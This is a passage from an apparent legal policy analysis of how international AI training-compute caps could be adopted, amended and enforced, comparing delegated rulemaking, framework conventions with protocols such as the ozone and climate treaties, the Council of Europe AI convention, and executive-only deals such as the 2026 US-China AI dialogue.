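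Before that, the government had to write new legislation for each change. According to the explanatory notes, *Section 106*, this caused delays, and inspectors in foreign ports could challenge British ships for failing to meet the current standard. Ministers still appear to be using the power, since a draft of *The Merchant Shipping Safety of Navigation Regulations 2027* refers to it. The drawback is that a rule can change without a vote or even a document for Parliament to look at. That may be acceptable for life rafts, but members of Parliament would probably want at least a notice and some time to object before a lower AI cap made a planned training run illegal.

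German law sets a different limit, on how far the government may develop a treaty without going back to parliament for approval. In April 1999 NATO's leaders approved a new Strategic Concept that provided for military operations in crises where nobody had attacked a member. The German parliament, the Bundestag, had approved the original treaty but did not vote on the new document. The PDS, a left-wing party, took the government to court.

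The Federal Constitutional Court (2001) ruled for the government. It held that when parliament approves a treaty, it approves a programme, and the government may develop the treaty within that programme without a new vote. A government that goes beyond the programme violates the Bundestag's rights, and even a minority party can sue. But the court set a high threshold for such a violation, requiring a break with the treaty's essential structure rather than a departure from individual provisions.

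The Strategic Concept stayed within that limit because NATO's purpose was still to preserve peace. The judges also relied on the Bundestag's other powers, since it controls the budget and must approve any deployment of German troops. In a 2007 case about the alliance's mission in Afghanistan, the Federal Constitutional Court again found no breach. Heiko Sauer criticized the earlier ruling in *Die NATO und das Verfassungsrecht* (2002), writing that the court had missed a chance to strengthen parliament's role.

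Under the German test, a government could almost certainly accept a lower number within a range that parliament had approved. A change from capping training to banning research on algorithms would be much harder to defend as part of the same programme. But the ruling concerns what Germany may agree to internationally. To forbid a German company from training a model, the government would also need a statute that authorises the ban. Article 80 of the constitution requires any law that lets ministers make regulations to specify the content, purpose and extent of that power.

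China has no general constitutional rule on how treaties become domestic law, and its practice differs by subject. For the Stockholm Convention, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress votes on new chemicals. The parties added nine chemicals in May 2009, but the Committee did not approve them until August 2013, and the change took effect for China the following March, almost five years after adoption. Ministries then announced the domestic bans. For the ozone treaty, ministries maintain the list of controlled gases under a State Council regulation. They added HFCs in 2021, the year China accepted the Kigali Amendment.

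China could therefore use the quicker ministerial route for an AI cap if its leaders chose to. A Chinese developer could not ask a court to strike down the underlying law, so legal challenges would cause less delay than in the United States. Foreign governments would also learn less from the process about whether China was enforcing the new cap.

### Halving a cap in the United States

Suppose the parties to an AI agreement vote to halve their cap, from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The American representative supports the change, and it takes effect in six months. An American developer is planning a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is legal under the old cap and illegal under the new one.

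If Congress wrote the old number into the law, both houses must pass a new statute to change it. The run would be legal until the bill passed, which could take weeks after an accident or years, as it did for the nuclear-material amendment. Congress might also choose a different number from the one in the annex. The developer could not argue that Congress had delegated too much, because Congress itself would have set the cap.

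Suppose Congress has instead authorised the commerce secretary to adopt new caps by regulation. The department publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule. At the pace of the methyl bromide rule, this takes nine months. A major rule normally can't take effect for another 60 days, so the new caps apply after eleven months, five months past the treaty deadline. In that time, the data centre in the earlier example could complete about 50 runs at the old limit.

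The department could save time by starting work before the international vote, as the health secretary does for drugs. It could also skip the comment period by invoking exceptions for foreign affairs or urgent need, but courts often read those exceptions narrowly. If a court threw out the rule for lack of a comment period, the department would lose more time than it had saved.

The developer would probably argue that the statute did not clearly authorise such a strict limit and that the department had failed to explain the limit. If the statute contained an intelligible principle, a claim that Congress had provided none would be weak after *Consumers’ Research*.

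**Dynamic incorporation.** If the statute forbids any run above the agreement's cap as amended from time to time, a new cap becomes domestic law on the date it takes effect under the treaty. This would give a developer its best constitutional argument, that an international body had made American criminal law. The government would answer that Congress had chosen the policy and that the American representative had agreed to the change. The government's argument might well succeed, but no Supreme Court decision clearly supports it, and the developer could ask a court to suspend the new cap during the case.

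Under any of these routes, it would be easier to sue against a cap than for one, because a developer that has to cancel a run has an obvious injury. The NRDC first lost its case because the judges thought the added risk to its members was too small, but they changed their minds after looking at lifetime risk instead of yearly risk. An expert for the methyl bromide industry put each person's risk of a nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000, and the EPA's expert put it at 1 in 129,000. Since the NRDC had nearly half a million members, the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer. Nobody has a comparable model of how many people an oversized training run would harm, so a group that wanted enforcement might never get a hearing if the commerce secretary refused to lower the cap.

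### Writing a delegation that can survive

Congress could reduce these risks when it approves the agreement. The statute should start with a principle for deciding which way to move the cap, such as keeping the capabilities developers can reach below a stated level of danger as training becomes more efficient. An instruction to act "in the public interest" would be much weaker, though courts have accepted similar phrases when the rest of the statute gave them meaning.

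It should also set outer limits, such as the range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP suggested earlier for the treaty. *Consumers' Research* does not require a number, and Kagan pointed out that a numerical ceiling can still leave an agency with enormous power. But the three dissenters wanted a rate or a ceiling in the tax statute before them, so a range might reassure judges who find the principle too loose. A range would also show that Congress had considered changes of this size, which would help against a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

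An American official should adopt each change in a published order. The official should work in a department whose head the president can dismiss, since Kavanaugh thinks that delegations to independent agencies raise separate constitutional problems. To prevent delay, Congress could follow the drug law and require a temporary order by the treaty's deadline while the department finishes the ordinary rule. Congress could also provide that the last valid cap stays in force if a court strikes down a new one. Otherwise, a successful lawsuit against a lower cap might leave no cap at all.

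Congress will probably want time to disapprove a new cap, but the Supreme Court limited how it can do this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed a student visa, and the House of Representatives voted to cancel their decision under a law that gave either house that power. The Court held that Congress can override such a decision only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. In 2025, Kavanaugh quoted a footnote from the case to make the converse point that an official who acts within a statute does not need a new vote of Congress.

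Congress therefore can't legally force the president to object to a new cap by a vote of both houses alone, because the measure must also go to the president, who may veto it. This limits how closely Congress could copy the Dutch system of tacit approval. Congress could still require the department to wait, say, 60 days before putting a new cap into effect, and guarantee a quick vote on a resolution of disapproval. But a president whose representative had supported the new cap would usually veto the resolution, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override the veto.

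Congress can get stronger control by providing that an official's order has no effect until Congress passes a law confirming it, which *Chadha* allows. That would be a poor rule for lowering an AI cap, because either house could keep the old cap in place by doing nothing, but it would suit an increase better. The statute could let a lower cap take effect unless Congress enacted a disapproval, and keep a higher cap out of American law until Congress passed a law approving it.

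## A framework convention with later protocols

Governments that cannot yet agree on a training cap could first sign a treaty on aims and institutions, then add the cap in a later treaty. Lawyers call the first treaty a framework convention and the later one a protocol. A protocol is a separate treaty, so it binds only the states that accept it.

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas describe what a framework convention normally contains. It sets aims and broad duties, such as taking "measures" to reach those aims. The duties, however vague, are binding once the convention enters into force. The convention also creates a conference of the parties, which meets regularly and negotiates protocols, and a secretariat to do the paperwork. It usually provides for reports and sets the procedure for adopting protocols. Most protocols are open only to states that have joined the convention.

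For AI, the convention might require governments to report large training runs. One protocol could then cap training compute, and another could share the benefits of AI with poorer countries. A state could join the convention and the benefit-sharing protocol but refuse the cap.

### The ozone treaties

The ozone treaties are the best argument for this design. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. After international negotiations began in 1982, it came to support a wider ban on sprays, along with Canada and the Nordic countries. The European Community preferred to limit production capacity, which would have cost its manufacturers little because they had capacity to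 spare.

Neither side gave way. At a conference on 22 March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a separate treaty from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It provided for research and exchanges of information but did not limit CFCs. The conference also asked for talks on a protocol, to finish by 1987 if possible.

Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirty months after the convention. It froze CFC consumption at 1986 levels and required richer countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s, while developing countries got ten more years. Negotiators wrote the protocol while legislatures were still considering the convention, and the protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, only about three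 months after the convention did.

Scientific agreement helped, although when governments signed, researchers had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. A few companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. In 1986 DuPont said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them, so companies that lost one product could expect to sell another. American officials also calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if other countries did nothing.

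Trade rules discouraged states from staying out. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and to prepare a list of products containing CFCs for a later ban. The 1986 baseline also helped because it kept countries from earning a larger allowance by raising production during the talks.

AI resembles CFCs in having few leading producers, and a ban on selling advanced chips to non-members could work against most states as the CFC import ban did. The other conditions are mostly missing. Experts disagree much more about the danger from advanced AI than they did about ozone by 1987. A company that gives up a more capable model has no substitute that customers would value as much, and a government that restrains its developers while others do not may lose its lead.

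### Kyoto and other late protocols

Governments copied the ozone design for climate change. The 1992 climate convention set richer countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. At their first conference, in 1995, the parties agreed that this was inadequate. They opened talks on binding targets for richer countries and ruled out new commitments for developing ones.

The US Senate objected to that division. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against signing any protocol that bound the United States without also committing developing countries to limits in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December with targets only for richer countries. Bill Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

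The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after 55 parties ratified it, including richer countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 percent of those emissions and Russia for 17 percent. Once the United States refused to ratify, Russia in effect had a veto. Russia ratified in November 2004, after the European Union had agreed to terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect the following February.

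| Framework convention | Adopted | First protocol | Adopted | In force | Years from convention's adoption to protocol in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1985 | Montreal | 1987 | 1989 | 3.8 |
| Biodiversity | 1992 | Cartagena | 2000 | 2003 | 11.3 |
| Climate | 1992 | Kyoto | 1997 | 2005 | 12.8 |
| Tobacco | 2003 | Illicit trade | 2012 | 2018 | 15.3 |

Later agreements took longer still. Villalobos and Maas note that the Paris Agreement entered into force 22 years after the climate convention, and the Nagoya Protocol 21 years after the biodiversity convention. These famous cases may not be typical. A 1979 convention on air pollution in Europe and North America has produced eight protocols, the first within five years.

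A late protocol matters less if the convention already contains duties with deadlines. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention has produced only one protocol, on smuggling, but the convention itself gave its parties three years to put health warnings on at least 30 percent of the main surfaces of a cigarette packet, and five years to ban tobacco advertising as far as their constitutions allowed.

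### Villalobos and Maas's proposal

Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention for AI partly to keep rival blocs in one system. Without one, they think, the United States and its allies might make a treaty on model safety with light obligations, while China led a group of developing countries into another that stressed sharing benefits and strictly controlling risks. A framework convention could cover the subjects of both treaties in general terms, and every member would know that it could take part in the later negotiations.

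Their other main argument is that governments do not yet know what AI systems will be able to do or which rules would work. If governments rush into a detailed treaty, they may be stuck with its mistakes for decades, because multilateral treaties are so hard to amend. Protocols let them wait for better evidence before settling the details.

Villalobos and Maas have serious reservations about their own proposal. AI may cause harm sooner than climate change, or harm that is harder to repair, so a slow first stage could be too risky. They cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that the need for a framework convention is a sign of political stalemate, which will also hold up the protocols. States may join the convention and then refuse every protocol that would burden them at all. The public might believe that governments had dealt with the problem.

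They therefore favour a hybrid, with detailed obligations where states already agree and general ones elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, regulated shipments in detail and left liability to a later protocol. For AI, they want the convention itself to contain clear prohibitions and to create an institution that can verify compliance from the start. If governments will not accept full verification, the convention should at least include a basic verification system that the conference of the parties can develop without a protocol. States should also have to negotiate a listed set of protocols, perhaps by fixed dates, and states that comply should get better access to markets and to the benefits of AI.

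The weak point of Villalobos and Maas's proposal is how much agreement it assumes among states. They rely on United Nations resolutions that call for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and on a growing view among governments and experts that some systems should be banned. But a government can vote for such a resolution without accepting any limit on its own companies. One of the prohibitions they suggest would cover highly advanced systems capable of "longer-range planning". Leading models can already complete some software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, so a ban worded this way might cover products already on sale, or governments might interpret it so narrowly that it covered almost nothing.

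Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2024 for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Their framework convention would aim to share AI's benefits, reduce severe global risks and ensure legitimate decisions about AI's future. Villalobos and Maas, who wrote their chapter to complement it, point to its proposed protocol on public safety and security. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 would instead set a training cap and require inspections from the start.

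### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that a preparatory study compared this form with an ordinary, more detailed convention. The study gave three reasons for choosing a framework: detailed obligations might be premature, more states would be willing to join, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation.

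*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. American officials had no comprehensive federal AI law to guide them and did not want to act before Congress did, so they pressed for rules on governments' own use of AI. European governments would be bound by the AI Act anyway and accepted a looser text in the hope of attracting more members. Stoyanova finds that the drafters weakened the protections as they went, partly by deciding to regulate private companies only indirectly.

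Parties must keep activities involving AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's summary, they must also assess risks, give people affected by an AI system an effective way to complain, and provide for people to be told when they are dealing with a machine. A conference of the parties will review how well they do this.

Under Article 3 of the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time. Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, while the European Union will apply the obligations through the AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention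 on Artificial Intelligence*.

The same article excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a frontier model is development of that kind. The preamble mentions the possibility of "further instruments" but imposes no duty to negotiate them. An instrument capping training would regulate an activity the convention mostly excludes, so a separate treaty would probably be simpler.

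The Council of Europe's AI convention would be hard to amend and easy to leave. Under Article 28, the Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment, and then every party must accept it before it takes effect. The United States would have no vote in the committee, but as a party it could block an amendment by refusing to accept it. A party can leave on about three months' notice. If negotiators copied these clauses for an AI cap, any member could stop the cap from changing and then leave before most legislatures had time to react.

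By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but the Dutch Treaty Database listed only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. In early December, the latest notices on the front page of the Council of Europe's treaty office mentioned no others. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. According to LexBlog, it then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The European Union is not a member state, so the four remaining ratifications must include at least three by member states. Even if all four came in mid-December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

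False reports of ratification have circulated for more than a year. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified, and gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force. None of the three had ratified, and France had not signed in its own name.

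The European Union took 20 months to ratify a treaty it had helped write, even though it already had a law to implement it. Its parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Other governments may need new legislation first. They may also hesitate because ratification would activate the conference of the parties, whose interpretations could gradually turn loose duties into firmer expectations, as Portfolio's article on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's work, *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), explains.

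Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty but for now serves mainly as a statement of support. Governments can improve their reputations somewhat by signing, without having to change much at home. Portfolio adds that signing is more than a gesture because signatories must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but a purpose this broad would be hard to defeat.

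### Limits from the first day

The main objection to a framework convention on AI is that it imposes no limits while the parties negotiate the protocols. Even the ozone treaties, the fastest in the table, took 45 months from the convention's adoption to binding limits. If capability doubled every seven months, it would grow about 90-fold in that time, though the earlier warning about using the formula for long delays applies here too. CFC production also kept growing after the ozone convention was signed. Governments could cut production later and the ozone layer could slowly recover, but a protocol cannot undo the training of a dangerous model.

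Defenders can reply that the convention itself could include a fixed interim limit on training compute, to last until a protocol replaces it. The parties could apply this limit provisionally from signature. They could also copy the ozone treaties' baseline by basing the limit on the largest run completed a year before the talks began. Rushing through a larger run during the negotiations would then not raise the limit.

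This would meet the objection, but the design would lose much of its appeal. Governments use a framework convention because they can sign it before they agree on the hard part, which here is the interim limit. The limit would also need domestic law to bind companies, so the legislature's vote on the convention would become a vote on the limit. The two stages would still be useful for questions that can wait, such as limits on computation after training, the sharing of benefits and the admission of more states.

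An interim limit would also weaken with time. Suppose it is 10²⁵ FLOP and efficiency triples each year. After thirty months, the time between the adoption of the ozone convention and the Montreal Protocol, the limit would allow models that would have needed about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at signing. If the protocol took as long as Kyoto's, the limit would allow models that would have needed more than 450 times the limit at signing. The interim limit therefore needs the falling default described earlier.

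Negotiators would have to decide what happens to the limit if no protocol follows. If it expires on a set date, a government that wants no limit only has to stall negotiations until then. If it continues indefinitely, a government that likes the limit can stall to keep it, and others may refuse to sign for fear of that. The second risk seems smaller, since a dissatisfied government could still give notice and leave.

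### Consent to each protocol

If a legislature must approve every protocol, each one gives opponents a new chance to block the agreement. Suppose a convention and three protocols each have a 70 percent chance of approval, and the votes are independent. The chance that all four pass is only 24 percent. The actual chance is probably higher, because legislators who support the first treaty will probably support the others. Staging also protects against a single defeat better than one large treaty does, because if the legislature rejects one protocol, the rest stay in force.

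The United States has joined some later protocols and stayed out of others. The Senate approved the ozone convention in 1986 and the Montreal Protocol in March 1988, by 83 votes to 0, so the second vote added only a few months. In 1992 it approved the climate convention, and its foreign relations committee recorded that any later agreement on binding targets would have to come back for a vote. That understanding probably made the convention easier to approve, but it also gave the Senate the power it used against Kyoto. The United States never ratified the biodiversity convention, so it could not join either of that convention's protocols.

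Separate votes can also break up a bargain. China might accept a cap in return for access to chips or a share of the benefits, and the United States might offer those only in return for the cap. If the cap and the benefits are in different protocols, each legislature can approve the one it likes and reject the other. Negotiators could provide that neither protocol takes effect without the other. The 1980 convention on inhumane weapons has a related rule that a state must accept at least two of its protocols to join. An AI convention could require every new member to accept the cap protocol.

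The parties also have to decide how many acceptances should bring the cap into force. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption. A similar rule based on computing capacity could bring an AI cap into force without China. In the earlier example, the United States had 70 percent of capacity, China 15 percent and all other members 15 percent. The United States and China together have 85 percent, but so do the United States and the other members without China. The protocol would therefore have to name both states, because any percentage they could reach by themselves could also be reached without China.

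The alternative is to let the executive accept protocols alone, which avoids repeated votes but means the legislature will have approved obligations it has never seen. The Montreal adjustments raise this problem only mildly because they revise existing controls, whereas a first cap on training would be a new obligation. A vaguer convention weakens the claim that a president who accepts such a cap is merely carrying out what the Senate approved. The German court's test would pose a similar problem, since a convention that promises only to make AI safe hardly sets out a programme for parliament to approve.

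The legislature could limit the risk by approving the convention and the cap protocol together, and letting the executive accept later protocols only if they cover listed subjects and stay within stated limits. For any other protocol, the legislature could promise a quick vote. Congress has done this for trade agreements, under rules that guarantee a vote within a fixed number of days and forbid amendments. Agreements under those rules need only a simple majority in each house, so senators who wanted to keep their two-thirds vote on treaties would have to be persuaded to give it up.

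## Leaving the agreement in executive hands

A president who can accept later protocols alone still needs the legislature to approve the convention itself. Governments could avoid that vote too by letting presidents and ministers make, revise and end the whole agreement. The United States and China have so far handled everything they have agreed on AI this way.

### The case for acting without Congress

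The best precedent is the cuts to short-range nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union announced in 1991. After a failed coup in Moscow, George H. W. Bush worried about who controlled the Soviet weapons. On 27 September he announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched weapons and remove those on its ships, and he invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads without a treaty or a vote. By contrast, the treaty on long-range weapons that they had signed that July had taken nine years to negotiate. The weakness was that neither side could inspect the other's withdrawals, and American officials later complained that Russia had not finished its own.

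An executive can act on AI just as fast. Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government ordered the company to restrict foreigners' access to it and to a stronger model, Mythos 5. By mid-July the government had lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but kept the one on Mythos 5, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). No treaty procedure described so far could impose a limit and partly remove it within five weeks. But MacCarthy and Schonander call the episode a debacle, so it is weaker evidence that an executive will act wisely than that it can act quickly.

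Executives can also run short trials that the Senate would be unlikely to spend a year debating. Two governments could try a cap for six months, find out whether inspectors can count chips in practice, and then change the cap or drop it.

Some of the work has to be secret. Under a June 2026 executive order, American agencies are to test frontier models' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that a published threshold could reveal what the United States can do in cyberspace. Inspectors under an AI agreement would also see chips and model weights that companies want to protect. The need for secrecy is a weak reason for avoiding the Senate, since senators can read classified annexes before they vote on a public text, but it is a better reason for leaving some later revisions unpublished.

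The votes are the most practical consideration. On 23 September 2026, a day before Xi Jinping's summit with Donald Trump in Washington, seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen wrote to Trump about AI. They asked for a formal agreement with China on how developers build, test and use advanced models, with technical ways to check compliance, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development.

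The 17 senators who signed the letter are 50 short of the 67 votes a treaty could need, and they did not promise to vote for whatever Trump negotiated. But the letter is a poor predictor of a vote, because Republican senators who would never sign a letter from Democrats might support an agreement negotiated by a Republican president.

### How an executive deal begins, changes and ends

Officials make a binding executive agreement by signing a text or exchanging notes. Two leaders can make a political commitment just by each announcing it. Congress usually learns of either afterwards. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report new executive agreements and certain important political commitments every month, and it can do so in classified form.

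Officials revise such a deal by agreeing on new wording. A president ends a binding agreement by following its exit clause or, if it has none, the default rules of treaty law. He can end a political commitment by announcing that it is over or by no longer keeping it.

American law limits what a president can promise alone. A 1961 statute allows only a treaty or an act of Congress to oblige the United States to limit its armaments "in a militarily significant manner", and it might well apply to a cap that also covered the Pentagon's own models. Binding private developers is the bigger problem. The June order to Anthropic relied on export-control law, which governs who may receive a technology. It is much less clear whether that law would let a president stop an American company from training a model in the United States for its own use. Without a new statute, a cap imposed by the executive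 alone would depend on the companies' cooperation or on an interpretation of existing law that they could challenge in court.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on 19 May, but the US government issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society. Reports that the two governments signed an AI safety pact that month are unconfirmed, and MacCarthy and Schonander describe the outcome only as a dialogue.

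The Chinese and US teams first discussed AI during trade consultations in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. After the Washington summit later that week, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

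| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text does not use the term. Such differences hardly matter for a meeting, but under a training cap, two governments that publish separate texts could each enforce a different rule and both claim to comply.

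Neither text defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the word covers a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said people close to the Chinese negotiators wanted the November talks to settle what each side must report and how quickly. It added that the channel could not remain a verbal promise and that failing to report should have consequences. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described plans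 for the channel on 10 November without saying whether it was working.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Spoken accounts of their unwritten understanding on military decisions differ. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, then that "no major military operation" should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that chose and struck a single truck on its own would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. In the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control and did not mention the military.

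The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Earlier that week he had said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, but whether it took place is unconfirmed.

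A change of government can end an executive arrangement without anyone formally withdrawing. Joe Biden's administration opened AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not outlast his presidency. Asia Society blames both governments for sending diplomats and security officials who lacked the expertise to test frontier models and had no authority over them. MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States did send technical experts but China sent political officials, so the two sides talked past each other.

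MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the new dialogue informal. They want each government to share its testing methods and adopt whatever precautions it thinks wise, whether or not the other does the same. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi each affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That approach suits precautions a government would take anyway, but not a cap, because neither government would hold its developers back for long unless the other did too.

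### Iran and Paris

Two well-known deals show how easily a president can undo what another president did alone.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The State Department said the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and that nobody had signed it, which made it a political commitment.

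Congress had given itself time to review the deal and could have passed a law blocking relief from American sanctions. Opponents in the Senate needed 60 votes to end debate on a resolution of disapproval and got 58. The deal survived with the support of 42 senators, fewer than the 67 a treaty would have needed.

The informal design made the Iran deal easy to adjust. In 2016, a commission of the participants decided that some uranium Iran could not readily recover would not count towards the 300-kilogram limit. No parliament had to ratify the change. But it loosened the limit, and outsiders could not judge it at the time because the participants kept this and similar decisions confidential until that December.

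The Iran nuclear deal was also easy to leave. Congress had never repealed its sanctions, so the president had to waive them again every few months. If he did nothing, the waivers would lapse, so American law favoured exit. On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that he was ending American participation and bringing the sanctions back, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was observing the deal's limits.

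Iran began exceeding the nuclear deal's limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by April 2021. Biden's negotiators tried to restore the deal and failed. By then Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges, and no agreement could undo that knowledge. Similarly, rejoining an AI agreement would not erase the models developers trained after a country left.

The Paris Agreement on climate change is a binding treaty under international law, but Barack Obama brought the United States into it in 2016 without asking the Senate. Its exit clause barred any notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement entered into force, and then required a year's wait after notice. When Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave, it therefore could not do so until 4 November 2020, 41 months later. Biden sent a letter to rejoin on his first day in office, and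 the United States became a party again 107 days after it had left. Trump ordered a second exit on 20 January 2025, and because the three-year bar had expired, he needed only about twelve months.

Congress never approved the Paris Agreement, but its exit clause, which other governments had helped write, kept the United States in it for most of Trump's first term. The Iran deal had no such clause. This suggests that a binding AI agreement with a waiting period for withdrawal could give a partner some protection even without a legislative vote. The protection is partly in name only, since Trump stopped pursuing the American emissions target as soon as he announced the exit.

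A president who can leave an agreement quickly can also rejoin it quickly, which helped when Biden returned the United States to the Paris Agreement. But only members of the 1992 climate convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so if the United States completes its withdrawal from the convention, a president would have to rejoin the convention before returning to Paris as Biden did.

### Whether treaties last longer

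These two deals are famous because presidents left them. Most executive agreements attract no attention and continue under one president after another. Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) compares how long treaties and executive agreements last, using several thousand agreements that the United States concluded from 1982 to 2012. It takes each agreement's duration from the State Department's lists of treaties in force and compares the two forms with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long two groups of patients live. This method can include agreements that were still in force when the data ended.

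Agreements made as Article II treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements. The gap remained after Nyarko adjusted for differences such as subject matter.

That does not prove that Senate approval kept the treaties in force, because governments may choose the treaty form for deals they already mean to keep. Suppose a deal that governments firmly intend to keep has a 2 percent chance of ending in a given year, and any other deal has a 10 percent chance. If 80 percent of treaties but only 20 percent of executive agreements are of the first kind, then on average 3.6 percent of treaties and 8.4 percent of executive agreements will end in the first year. Executive agreements would end at more than twice the rate of treaties even though the form had no effect. Adjusting for subject matter removes some of this problem, but no database records how firmly a president intended to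 keep a deal.

If China wants to know whether an American president is serious, his willingness to seek 67 Senate votes is useful evidence, even if the vote itself changes nothing. Nyarko himself sees the treaty mainly as a way to show stronger commitment. But the comparison is much less useful to negotiators who hope the treaty form will keep a reluctant successor in the agreement.

It also covers mostly routine business, such as aid, trade and taxes. Many of the executive agreements rested on statutes Congress had already passed, so they are poor examples of a president acting alone. An agreement may also end because governments replaced it with a better one, so in a field that changes as fast as AI, a short-lived agreement would not always be a failure.

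### Consensus without legislatures

Executives can also be slow. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. Its 42 members include the United States and Russia but not China. It is a political commitment, and each member applies the shared control lists through its own law. Experts review the lists every year, and the members adopt changes by consensus, usually in December.

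For many years this worked well. The lists control computers above a certain speed, measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second, adjusted for the type of processor). Members raised the limit from 0.75 in 2006 to 29 by the end of 2017, about 39-fold, without any ratification.

Domestic implementation could still take years. In 2013 the members agreed to controls on software for breaking into other people's computers. When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2015, security companies objected, probably rightly, that it would also stop them from sharing information about flaws they needed to fix. The department went back to the other members, who narrowed the controls in 2017. It issued its rule only in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement on the controls.

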